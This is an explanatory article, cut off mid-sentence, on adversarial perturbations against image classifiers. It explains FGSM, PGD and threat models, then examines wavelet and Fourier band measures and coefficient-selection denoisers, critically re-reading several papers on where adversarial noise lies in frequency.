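# Adversarial noise across frequency bands, and denoising by selecting wavelet detail coefficients

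## What are adversarial perturbations, frequency bands and wavelet coefficients?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The input may be a photograph given to a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes) or a recording given to a speech recogniser to transcribe. People usually notice nothing odd in the altered photograph or recording. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early examples of such attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes from a model's gradients, for both linear models and neural networks.

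Many defences treat the perturbation as noise and try to filter it out before the input reaches the model. The filters tend to act on fine detail because this noise is commonly thought to lie mostly in the high frequencies. Some split the image with a wavelet transform, set some of the detail coefficients to zero, and rebuild an image from the remaining coefficients.

### The perturbation and its budget

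Adding a perturbation δ to an input x that the classifier labels correctly gives the altered input x′ = x + δ. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call x′ adversarial if the classifier's label changes, the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, and x′ is a valid input (no pixel darker than black or brighter than white). The maximum distance ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget.

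The distance is really a stand-in for something harder to measure. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, put the human into the definition: the model's label changes and a human annotator's label does not. Nobody can run a human inside an optimisation loop, so researchers bound a norm of δ instead, nearly always one of these two:

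- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²). It limits the total change and leaves the attacker free to concentrate it.

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If an attacker moves all of them by 8/255, the l2 norm comes to about 1.74. The same l2 budget would also pay for turning three values all the way from 0 to 1 and leaving the other 3,069 alone, which looks completely different. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, make this complaint about l2: at equal norm, a perturbation packed into a patch is easier to see than one spread across the picture. (Units are a further nuisance. Some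 papers write the budget as a fraction of the pixel range and others in steps out of 255, so an epsilon of 0.03 and an epsilon of 8 can be about the same thing.)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes matter using a single linear unit, which multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the products. Suppose an attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Every term then moves the sum the same way, and the total shift is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a fixed ε, the shift therefore grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, it is about 96m. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel, which is why ordinary noise of the same size does so little harm. An adversarial perturbation is "noise" only in a loose sense, because its values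 are coordinated.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, carries this idea over to a whole network by taking one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient of the loss L, the quantity that training tries to make small:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

where y is the correct label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the step pixel by pixel: the gradient determines whether each pixel should get brighter or darker, and then all of them shift at once. It also points out that FGSM's inventors built it for speed, with no attempt to find the smallest perturbation that works. It works well enough. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale and drove a simple classifier to an error rate of 99.9%.

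Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, and after each step projects the result back into the set of inputs the budget allows. For the l-infinity norm, the projection clips every value to within ε of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from many random points inside the budget and found that the runs ended at similar loss values. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients can do much better than PGD.

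PGD can make a model look more robust than it is. It can stall if the step size is badly chosen, and when a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss can round to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to move in. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack addresses these problems with an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning: two versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses; FAB, which searches for a nearby misclassified point; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them the robust accuracy (the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly) fell by more than 10% from what the original papers had claimed. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the attack and its budget are reported with it.

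### What the attacker knows

An attacker who knows more about the system does more damage with the same perturbation budget. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally and can at most send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall between these two.

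FGSM and PGD need gradients, so the attacker needs full access to a model, but it doesn't have to be the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then uses it against the target. This often works because models with different architectures and training data tend to fail on the same altered inputs. Transfer attacks are still weaker than white-box attacks, which use the target's own gradients. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist PGD on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. The network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks.

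An adaptive attack takes account of the defence as well as the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who exploits knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can design a new attack using knowledge of the new version.

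For denoising defences, it is important to distinguish "white-box" from "adaptive" attacks, because an attacker can know the classifier without knowing the denoiser. Two set-ups from the wavelet literature differ in what the attacker can access. In *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) computed perturbations with the gradients of an undefended classifier and then passed the attacked images through their denoiser. The attacker knew everything about the classifier and nothing about the denoiser, which the paper calls a grey-box setting. In *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2022) assumed an attacker who never saw the target's weights but could query the denoiser and classifier as a single unit and train a substitute to imitate the pair. This is a partly adaptive transfer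 attack.

NIST counts adaptive attacks as a kind of white-box attack in which the evaluator explicitly tracks what the attacker knows about the mitigations. This tracking matters because a denoiser that stops a PGD perturbation may only have disturbed a pattern that the attacker tuned to a pipeline without the denoiser.

AutoAttack doesn't settle this either, because it is a fixed set of attacks that Croce and Hein offer as a minimum test for new defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since each defence needs an attack tailored to it.

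### Frequency in an image and in a recording

Frequency in a recording is the number of times per second the air pressure goes up and down, measured in hertz (Hz). A hum has a low frequency, and the hiss of an "s" has a high one. A recording with 16,000 samples per second can represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, half the sampling rate.

Frequency in an image describes how quickly brightness changes across space. Along a row of pixels, brightness changes slowly across a clear sky, which is low frequency, and abruptly from pixel to pixel across gravel or a printed page, which is high frequency. The highest possible frequency is half a cycle per pixel, where light and dark pixels alternate. Images have two directions, so a pattern of vertical stripes has a high horizontal frequency and a vertical frequency of zero. As a rule of thumb, Zhang and colleagues assign smooth backgrounds and areas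 of uniform colour to the low frequencies, and edges, texture and noise to the high ones. A frequency band is any range of frequencies.

The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of pure waves. For a recording x with N samples, the coefficient of the wave that completes k cycles over the whole recording is

X[k] = Σₙ x[n] · e^(−2πikn/N)

and its magnitude shows how much of that wave the signal contains. For an image there is one such coefficient for every pair of a horizontal and a vertical frequency. (The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, is a close relative built from cosines only.) Every wave runs the full length of the signal, and this is the transform's weakness. A click one second into a recording and the same click three seconds in have identical Fourier magnitudes. The timing survives only in the phases, the offsets of the waves against one another, where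 it is very hard to read.

The short-time Fourier transform deals with that by cutting the recording into short overlapping windows and transforming each one separately. The result is a grid of values over time and frequency, and a plot of their magnitudes is called a spectrogram. Longer windows distinguish frequencies more finely but locate sounds less precisely in time. At 16,000 samples per second, a 25-millisecond window holds 400 samples and gives frequencies 40 Hz apart. A 100-millisecond window reduces the spacing to 10 Hz, but leaves it uncertain when a sound occurred within that tenth of a second. The analyst has to choose one window length for all frequencies.

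The discrete wavelet transform (DWT) balances precision in time against precision in frequency differently in each band. It uses short wavelets for high frequencies, where events tend to be brief, and long ones for low frequencies. Each coefficient corresponds to one band and one position in the signal, so the transform shows roughly which frequencies are present and where.

### How the wavelet transform splits a signal

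One level of the DWT passes a recording through a low-pass filter and a high-pass filter and keeps every second output of each. The low-pass outputs are called approximation coefficients and form a coarser copy of the recording. The high-pass outputs are called detail coefficients and contain what that copy lacks. The next level splits only the approximation coefficients in the same way. At 16,000 samples per second, three levels give detail bands of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 Hz, 2,000 to 4,000 Hz and 1,000 to 2,000 Hz, plus an approximation below 1,000 Hz. The borders between bands are not sharp because real filters overlap.

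For an image, the transform filters along the rows and then along the columns, so one level produces four bands. LL is low-pass in both directions, and it is the approximation. LH, HL and HH are high-pass in at least one direction and hold the detail: two of them respond to edges that run horizontally or vertically, and HH to diagonal and checkerboard patterns. (Authors disagree about which of the middle two is LH and which is HL. Nothing below depends on it.)

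The simplest wavelet is the Haar wavelet, whose filters only add and subtract neighbours. Take a block of four pixels:

10 8
6 4

In its orthonormal form the transform computes four numbers, each half of a signed sum.

- Approximation: (10 + 8 + 6 + 4)/2 = 14
- Left column minus right column: (10 − 8 + 6 − 4)/2 = 2
- Top row minus bottom row: (10 + 8 − 6 − 4)/2 = 4
- One diagonal minus the other: (10 − 8 − 6 + 4)/2 = 0

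The approximation is twice the average brightness, and the details 2, 4 and 0 describe how the block differs from a uniform one. The pixels can be recovered exactly from these coefficients. For example, the top left pixel is (14 + 2 + 4 + 0)/2 = 10. The energy, meaning the sum of squares, also stays the same. It is 100 + 64 + 36 + 16 = 216 for the pixels and 196 + 4 + 16 + 0 = 216 for the coefficients. Because the transform is orthonormal, the l2 size of any change is the same whether measured on pixels or on coefficients.

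The transform is also linear, so the coefficients of an attacked image are the coefficients of the clean image plus those of the perturbation. Suppose an attacker adds 1 to the top left and bottom right pixels and subtracts 1 from the other two. The block becomes 11, 7, 5, 5. Its approximation is still 14 and its first two details are still 2 and 4, but the diagonal detail has changed from 0 to 2. The whole perturbation is in the HH band, and its energy is 4 whether computed from the pixels or the coefficients. If the attacker had instead added 1 to all four pixels, the whole perturbation would have been in LL. Both perturbations have the same l-infinity and l2 norms, so limiting either norm does not determine which band a perturbation falls in.

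The same decomposition applies to one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 values. The first level splits the channel into four bands of 16 by 16. The second level splits only the LL band, into four bands of 8 by 8.

| Band | Size | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 detail (LH, HL, HH) | three of 16 × 16 | 768 |
| Level 2 detail (LH, HL, HH) | three of 8 × 8 | 192 |
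| Level 2 approximation (LL) | one of 8 × 8 | 64 |

That makes 960 detail coefficients and 64 approximation coefficients per channel. Nayak and colleagues use the same two-level split, but with a Daubechies wavelet, and some wavelets in that family have longer filters than Haar's. The counts stay the same if the software treats the image as wrapping around at its edges. With other edge rules, longer filters produce a few extra coefficients.

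Any rule that keeps 10% of the detail coefficients chooses 96 from a pool in which four-fifths belong to the finest level.

The ordinary DWT never splits a detail band again, so its finest band covers the upper half of a recording's frequency range. Wavelet packets split the detail bands too, at every level. In the recording above, three levels of packets give eight bands, each about 1,000 Hz wide, while the DWT gives four of unequal width. In the 32-by-32 channel, two full levels of packets give 16 bands of 64 coefficients each. Zhang and colleagues prefer packets for studying perturbations because packets split the detail bands, although their scheme divides each band into two, while the standard two-dimensional transform divides it into four.

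In wavelet packets, a band label with more high-pass steps does not always mean a higher frequency. Keeping every second sample of a high-pass band reverses the order of its frequencies, so the "low-pass" half of the 4,000 to 8,000 Hz band contains 6,000 to 8,000 Hz.

### Denoising by selection, and why band and size differ

Wavelet denoisers transform the image, leave the approximation unchanged, change or delete some of the detail coefficients, and apply the inverse transform. The classifier receives only the rebuilt image. Different designs add different steps to this process. Mustafa and colleagues first separate brightness from colour, and after denoising they pass the image through a network that raises its resolution. Nayak and colleagues add a network trained to restore lost detail.

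The classical way to choose coefficients is to compare each one with a threshold t. Hard thresholding keeps a coefficient w unchanged if |w| ≥ t and sets it to zero otherwise. Soft thresholding also sets the small coefficients to zero, but it reduces the magnitude of the others by t, so w becomes max(0, 1 − t/|w|) · w.

On the Haar block, with details 2, 4 and 0 and a threshold of 3, hard thresholding leaves 0, 4 and 0. The inverse transform then gives a top row of 9, 9 and a bottom row of 5, 5, which keeps the difference between the rows but removes the smaller difference between the columns. Soft thresholding leaves 0, 1 and 0, which gives rows of 7.5, 7.5 and 6.5, 6.5. Mustafa and colleagues choose soft thresholding because a hard cut-off introduces abrupt changes and, in their experience, over-smooths and reduces accuracy on clean images. On a single block at a fixed threshold, soft thresholding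 smooths more, as the example shows, so their preference must be based on how the whole procedure behaves on real images.

Setting the threshold t too high blurs the image, while setting it too low lets noise through. VisuShrink, a standard rule, sets t = σ√(2 ln n) for an image of n pixels with noise level σ, which is about 3.7σ for 1,024 pixels. BayesShrink, another standard rule, computes a separate threshold for each band by dividing the noise variance by the standard deviation of the clean signal in that band, so bands with strong content get a lower threshold. Mustafa and colleagues tried both and found BayesShrink better. However, BayesShrink assumes Gaussian noise that is independent of the image, whereas an adversarial perturbation is not Gaussian and depends on the image, since the attacker computes it from the image.

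Top-k selection keeps the k percent of detail coefficients with the largest magnitude. This is hard thresholding with a threshold t that varies from image to image. With 960 detail coefficients and a retention rate of 10%, t is the magnitude of the 96th largest. Top-k therefore keeps as many coefficients from a plain photograph as from a busy one, whereas a fixed t would keep far more from the busy one. Bottom-k keeps the smallest coefficients, and random-k selects them at random, regardless of magnitude. All three keep the same number of coefficients, so comparing them tests whether magnitude is a good guide to what to keep.

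Selecting coefficients by magnitude is not the same as selecting them by frequency. "High-frequency" describes the band a coefficient belongs to and "high-magnitude" describes its size, though people confuse the two. In the finest band, a crisp black-on-white edge produces large coefficients and faint grain produces small ones. Coarse bands also hold large coefficients where a broad shape stands out from its background, and small ones where the shading barely changes.

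A low-pass filter and a threshold therefore change the same picture differently. Take a block with a sharp vertical edge, where both rows read 200, 40. Its approximation is 240, and its details are 160, 0 and 0. Deleting the high-frequency band sets all four pixels to 120, which destroys the edge, while a threshold of 20 leaves the edge unchanged. Mustafa and colleagues make the same argument for wavelets, that smoothing removes all the higher frequencies whereas thresholding keeps the large coefficients that mark significant features.

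However, magnitude also doesn't always separate the perturbation from the image. A first-level Haar coefficient is half a signed sum of four pixels, so if the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8, the coefficient can move by at most 16. On a flat patch, the detail coefficients contain only the perturbation, and a threshold of 20 removes it. On an edge, a coefficient of 160 may become 176, and hard thresholding or top-k selection will keep all 176, including the perturbation. Selection removes only the noise in the coefficients it discards. In the earlier block, the perturbation raised the diagonal detail from 0 to 2, and a genuine difference between the columns also measured 2, so no rule based on magnitude alone could have kept one and dropped the other.

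## In which bands of an image does adversarial noise lie?

Published answers to this question contradict one another. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing the field before adding a study of their own, cite papers that tie adversarial noise to high frequencies, attacks that succeed through low frequencies, and papers which conclude that the noise belongs to neither. Much of the disagreement comes from what people measured. At least four measures are in use, and the same perturbation can look evenly spread under one of them and strongly high-frequency under another:

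- Absolute energy is the sum of squares of the perturbation's own coefficients in a band, often given as a share of the total.
- Relative energy is the perturbation's energy in a band divided by the clean image's energy in that band.
- Cosine similarity compares the clean and the attacked coefficients of a band as two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
- The removal test takes a band out of the perturbation, adds the rest back to the clean image, and counts how many images the classifier now gets right.

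Only the removal test involves the classifier. Absolute energy, relative energy and similarity can all be worked out for noise that fools nobody.

### Absolute energy, and what chance alone would give

Before calling a perturbation high-frequency, one needs to know what a perturbation with no preference looks like. Take one colour channel of 32 by 32 pixels and toss a coin for each pixel, moving it up or down by 8 steps out of 255. Any coefficient of an orthonormal transform is a weighted sum of these changes, w = Σ aᵢδᵢ, and its squared weights add up to 1. The coin tosses are independent, so the cross terms average to zero and

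E[w²] = 8² · Σ aᵢ² = 64

for every coefficient in every band. A band's expected energy is then just 64 times the number of coefficients in it. For the two-level transform this gives:

| Band | Coefficients | Expected energy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 detail | 768 | 49,152 | 75% |
| Level 2 detail | 192 | 12,288 | 18.75% |
| Level 2 approximation | 64 | 4,096 | 6.25% |

On average, three quarters of a random pattern's energy lies in the finest detail bands, simply because those bands contain three quarters of the coefficients. About 19 in 20 patterns fall within four percentage points of this average.

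An FGSM perturbation also moves every pixel up or down by the full budget (except where pixels are clipped at black or white), so it has the same total energy as the coin-toss pattern and differs only in arrangement. A random pattern has three quarters of its energy in the finest bands, so finding 75% of an FGSM perturbation's energy there would not be evidence that it is concentrated in high frequencies, but finding 90% would. Deleting all 768 of the finest coefficients would remove three quarters of a random pattern's energy but only half of its l2 norm, since the norm is the square root of the energy.

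Energy can also be divided among bands of Fourier coefficients. By Parseval's theorem, which *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) uses to characterise image corruptions, the band energies add up to the mean squared change per pixel, up to a constant factor. Most papers sort an image's Fourier coefficients into rings by their distance from zero frequency. The outer rings contain more coefficients, so summing the energy in each ring gives a different spectrum from averaging it. Summing puts about three quarters of a random pattern's energy in the top octave (from half the highest frequency up to the highest), while averaging gives a flat spectrum in which the top octave takes up half the area under the curve. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) averages over rings, divides by the total and then works in octaves, so its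 "proportion of energy" has a different baseline from a proportion of wavelet energy.

Measured this way, ordinary attacks reach into the high frequencies. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) compares ring-averaged spectra of perturbations and finds that attacks which adjust pixels directly spread their energy well out from zero frequency. Its own attack adjusts the compressed code of a generative model and decodes the result into an image, and the perturbation's energy stays close to zero frequency. The absolute distribution of energy across frequencies therefore depends a good deal on how the attacker searches.

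Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, plot the magnitude spectra of the noise from several common attacks. They find the noise concentrated at high frequencies, with spectra that differ considerably in shape and strength between attacks. If the curves show averages over rings of frequencies, as the band formula in their method does, random noise would give a flat curve, and the rise would mean that the attacks do concentrate noise at high frequencies. If the curves show sums, the curve for random noise would rise too. Plotting random noise on the same axes would show whether adversarial noise is more concentrated at high frequencies than random noise is.

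Huang and colleagues also report that Gaussian noise resembles adversarial noise more closely when it is shaped to suit each image. The KL divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, drops from 0.50 to 0.16. They shape the noise by multiplying independent random values, pixel by pixel, by an intensity map. The values remain independent after this scaling, so the expected energy is still equal at every frequency. The closer match therefore can't come from putting the noise in the right bands on average, but it may come from making the noise strong in the right parts of the image.

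### Energy relative to the image

Photographs have little energy at high frequencies. A common approximation is the 1/f² law, under which the energy per coefficient falls by a factor of four each time the frequency doubles. *BlurGuard* (2025) treats this law as the mark of a natural scene. The next table adds the coin-toss noise, which has 64 units of energy per coefficient, to an invented image that obeys the law. The ratio r is the size of the noise divided by the size of the image, so r² is the energy of the noise divided by the energy of the image.

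| Frequency | Image energy | Noise energy | Rise in the spectrum | r | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 | 64 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 64 | 4% | 0.2 | 0.981 |
| 4 | 400 | 64 | 16% | 0.4 | 0.928 |
| 8 | 100 | 64 | 64% | 0.8 | 0.781 |
| 16 | 25 | 64 | 256% | 1.6 | 0.530 |

Every row has the same noise, and only the image changes. But someone who looked only at the last three columns would conclude that the noise lies in the high-frequency bands.

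This explains why, in many papers' plots, the spectra of clean and attacked images coincide at low frequencies and diverge at high ones. Huang and colleagues show such a pair of curves, and *BlurGuard* finds a similar departure from the natural curve in images that carry l-infinity noise to protect them against AI editing. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, average the log amplitudes of 1,000 images and subtract the clean average from the attacked one, which gives the logarithm of a ratio. They also find the difference mainly at middle and high frequencies. These plots show that the noise falls off less steeply with frequency than the image does, which would also be true of noise spread evenly across all frequencies.

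Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed relative measurements in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*. They attacked 512 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using PGD and AutoAttack under both norms and at several budgets. The models were ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). For each frequency, they averaged the percentage by which the attack changed the amplitude, and the absolute difference in phase. Both averages tend to rise steadily with frequency.

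The phase difference looks like an absolute measure, since it involves no division. The division is hidden in the geometry, though. Write the clean Fourier coefficient as X and the attacked one as

X · (1 + K·e^(iφ))

where K is the noise amplitude divided by the image amplitude, and φ is the angle between the two. For small K the amplitude changes by a fraction K·cos φ and the phase by K·sin φ radians. If φ is random, both have the same average size, 2K/π. With K = 0.1, the amplitude is off by about 6% and the phase by about 0.06 radians, a little under 4 degrees. So for small noise the two curves are two readings of one number, the noise-to-image ratio. They separate only when the noise outgrows the image, because a phase can't be wrong by more than half a turn and a percentage has no ceiling.

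Pei and colleagues contrast this pattern with the Gaussian noise that diffusion-based purifiers add to an image before cleaning it, which they say damages all frequencies indiscriminately. The comparison switches scales. For Gaussian noise they analyse the plain difference in amplitude, and its variance comes out almost the same at every frequency. For adversarial noise they plot the percentage difference. On the percentage scale, Gaussian noise would give a rising curve as well, since the amplitude it is divided by keeps shrinking. (They put the fall in image amplitude at the second or third power of frequency. The 1/f² law is about energy, so it has amplitude falling only as 1/f. A steeper fall would make the curve rise faster still.)

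The relative measure, the ratio of noise to image, is still the right one for deciding which coefficients of an attacked image to trust when rebuilding the clean image. Pei and colleagues keep the low-frequency amplitudes in their purifier because the attack leaves them nearly intact. But the ratio is a poor guide to where most of the noise is, or to which part of it fools the classifier.

### Cosine similarity in wavelet-packet bands

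Zhang and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between clean and attacked images in each frequency band, and took low similarity to mean a large perturbation. They used 1,000 correctly classified images from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They attacked four models, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, with FGSM and PGD, and split the images into bands with three levels of wavelet packets.

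What that number measures follows from a short calculation. Let w be the vector of clean coefficients in a band and n the noise in the same band. The similarity of w and w + n is

cos θ = w·(w + n) / (‖w‖ · ‖w + n‖)

If the noise is orthogonal to the image in that band, then w·n = 0, the numerator is ‖w‖², and the length of w + n is √(‖w‖² + ‖n‖²). Dividing through by ‖w‖² leaves

cos θ = 1/√(1 + r²), with r = ‖n‖/‖w‖

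So cosine similarity is also a relative measure, and it depends on the noise only through the ratio r. Random noise is very nearly orthogonal to any given image once a band has a few hundred coefficients. Adversarial noise may not be, because the attacker computes it from the image, and the formula is then only approximate. At the extreme, an attacker who doubled every coefficient in a band would leave the similarity at exactly 1.

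After one split, the average cosine over all datasets, models and attacks was 0.9989 for the low band and 0.7826 for the high band. Rearranging the formula as r = √(1/cos²θ − 1) gives a noise-to-image ratio of about 0.05 in the low band and 0.80 in the high band, a 17-fold difference. Noise spread evenly across the two bands would produce the same ratios on an image with roughly 290 times as much energy in its low band as in its high band. Such images are ordinary. For example, two neighbouring pixels with an average brightness of 128 and a difference of 15 have about that energy ratio. The paper's table has rows for FGSM and PGD but none for a random pattern, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the attack.

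The attacks differ mostly in the size of their noise. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, when the similarities are converted to ratios, PGD noise is about a quarter smaller than FGSM noise in both the high and low bands. PGD's higher similarity in the high band (0.865, compared with 0.799 for FGSM) is therefore not evidence that it avoids high frequencies.

In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues present their main claim, which concerns the finer splits: significant perturbations lie in the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands, a pattern they call counterintuitive. In the conclusion, they state the opposite, placing most perturbations in the lower-frequency components of high-frequency bands. The uncertainty is over the order of steps in labels such as "da", where "a" stands for a low-pass step and "d" for a high-pass step. In the captions and most of the text, "da" means the high half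 of band "a", with the newest step written first.

The two readings can be checked against the paper's own numbers. An orthonormal split conserves the energy of both the image and the noise, so a band's noise-to-image ratio must lie between the ratios of its two halves. By the formula above, the same holds for its similarity. According to the captions, band "d" splits into "ad" and "dd". The average similarities are 0.783 for "d", 0.927 for "ad" and 0.823 for "dd", so the whole band would be more disturbed than either half. This happens for every dataset, model and attack in the table. If the labels are read from left to right, the halves of "d" are "da" at 0.676 and "dd" at 0.823, and 0.783 falls between them. All six splits in the table pass this check when read from left to right, but two fail under the paper's reading.

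Left to right is also how a common Python library names its bands: in PyWavelets' *Wavelet Packets*, the documentation of that feature, "ad" is a child of "a". The same page lists the eight third-level bands in order of frequency. The order isn't alphabetical, because of the frequency reversal described earlier. Here are Zhang and colleagues' averages in that order, with the ratios that the formula implies:

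| Band, from low to high frequency | Average similarity | Implied ratio r |
|---|---|---|
| aaa | 0.9996 | 0.03 |
| aad | 0.9713 | 0.24 |
| add | 0.9385 | 0.37 |
| ada | 0.8994 | 0.49 |
| dda | 0.8506 | 0.62 |
| ddd | 0.7702 | 0.83 |
| dad | 0.6915 | 1.04 |
| daa | 0.6473 | 1.18 |

The similarity falls at every step. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the labels meant something else, but this reading of them is inferred from the numbers, and Zhang and colleagues do not state it. If this reading is right, "daa" is the top eighth of the frequency range and the counterintuitive pattern disappears. The disturbance then grows with frequency relative to the image, which is an ordinary finding and agrees with Pei and colleagues. Noise spread evenly across frequencies would produce the same pattern in a photograph.

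### Removing a band from the perturbation

A band can contain plenty of noise that does nothing to the classifier. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, tested this by assuming something no real defender has, namely an exact copy of the perturbation. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs with full knowledge of the classifier, a ResNet-152, split each perturbation into the four bands LL, LH, HL and HH, deleted some of the bands and added the rest back to the clean photograph. The photograph itself lost nothing, so any change in accuracy came from the noise alone. The classifier scored 79% on clean images. Under PGD, with budgets in steps out of 255, it scored:

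| Bands removed from the noise | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 2% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| LH | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| HL | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| HH | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| LL, LH and HL | 70% | 70% | 70% | 72% |

No single band is enough to restore the classifier's accuracy, and the low-frequency LL band helps most. The often-quoted 72%, from the last row, is the accuracy at the smallest budget after deleting three of the four bands and leaving only HH. Niu and colleagues describe it more loosely as the result of processing both high and low frequencies, and recommend that defences do the same. If the noise is spread evenly across the bands, this deletes 75% of its energy, so some of the improvement must come from simply having less noise.

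The band that contains the noise also matters. Niu and colleagues deleted LH, HL and HH together, leaving only LL, and report that the remaining noise still attacked strongly. The classifier mostly recovers when only HH is left but not when only LL is left, even though each band contains a quarter of the coefficients. This may simply be because LL contains more of the noise's energy, but the paper does not give the energy in each band.

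This limits any denoiser that works on a single level of detail coefficients and leaves the approximation alone. At best, such a denoiser would remove all the noise from the detail coefficients without removing any of the picture. Niu and colleagues created exactly that situation, and the attack still fooled the classifier. A second or third level of decomposition would turn part of LL into detail coefficients that the denoiser could also process.

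Because the noise is redundant, a band may contribute to a misclassification even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose an image is misclassified once the perturbation shifts some internal score by 30, and that LL contributes 40 to the shift while LH, HL and HH contribute 20 each. Removing any one band leaves a shift of at least 60, so the image is still misclassified. LL alone is enough to cause the misclassification, while HH alone is not. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the table.

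Niu and colleagues found the same redundancy among pixels. When they deleted a random 80% of the perturbation from FGSM at a budget of 8, accuracy rose only from 11% to 17%. This result is hard to compare directly with the 70% for noise that survives in HH alone because the attacks differ, even though similar fractions remain (a fifth of the pixels and a quarter of the coefficients). Niu and colleagues observe that random deletion weakens FGSM noise less than PGD noise because FGSM's distortions are larger.

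Chen and colleagues ran a related test that seems to suggest the opposite. They passed clean and attacked images through a low-pass filter and gradually raised its cut-off. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks (which slide small filters across the image) were about equally accurate on clean and attacked images when only low frequencies came through. As the cut-off rose, their accuracy on attacked images rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to zero. Vision transformers already had a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between clean and attacked accuracy at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack on convolutional networks lies in the middle and high frequencies, and the attack on transformers in the low and middle ones.

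Their filter blurs the picture along with the noise, so the 40% peak reflects both the accuracy gained by removing noise and the accuracy lost by removing image detail. To separate the two effects, they also built hybrid images that combine the attacked image's frequencies below the cut-off with the clean image's frequencies above it. As the cut-off rose, accuracy fell gradually from the clean level to the attacked level, which suggests that no single narrow band accounts for the attack's full effect.

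ResNet-152 is also a convolutional network, yet LL mattered most to it. This may be partly because the two papers use "low" differently. After one wavelet level, LL covers frequencies up to half the highest in each direction, and Chen and colleagues would call much of that range the middle. Both results could hold if the damage comes largely from the upper part of LL. The papers also use different image sizes, and neither tests this explanation directly.

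*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) compares adversarial noise with random noise, which most of these studies don't do. It removes the middle and high frequencies from images and measures how far the internal features of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, move. The features of attacked images shift abruptly, even at a budget of 1/255, while those of clean images and images with Gaussian noise of up to 4/255 barely move. Gaussian noise also has energy in those bands, so energy at high frequencies can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that filtering breaks up the coordination of the attacker's noise, which Gaussian noise never had.

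An attack can also succeed in a band that it doesn't usually favour. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) confined PGD to either low or high frequencies when attacking vision-language models, which take both images and text, and found both versions highly effective. Zhang and colleagues confined an attack that only queries the model to chosen bands. It adds or subtracts a small amount at random coefficients and keeps each change that lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. Against ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 95.5% of images when confined to "aaa", the lowest band. In "daa" and "dad", the two bands with the lowest similarity, it succeeded on 64% and 82%, with larger perturbations on average. Using all three bands raised the rate to 99.5%. The lowest band was therefore the most effective of the three to attack alone, although FGSM and PGD had left a similarity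 of 0.9996 there, and a denoiser that edits only detail coefficients leaves that band unchanged.

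## What decides which bands the noise occupies?

An attack that follows gradients, such as FGSM or PGD, has no preferred frequency. Its noise ends up in the bands where the loss is steepest. For a small perturbation δ and a gradient g, the loss rises by about

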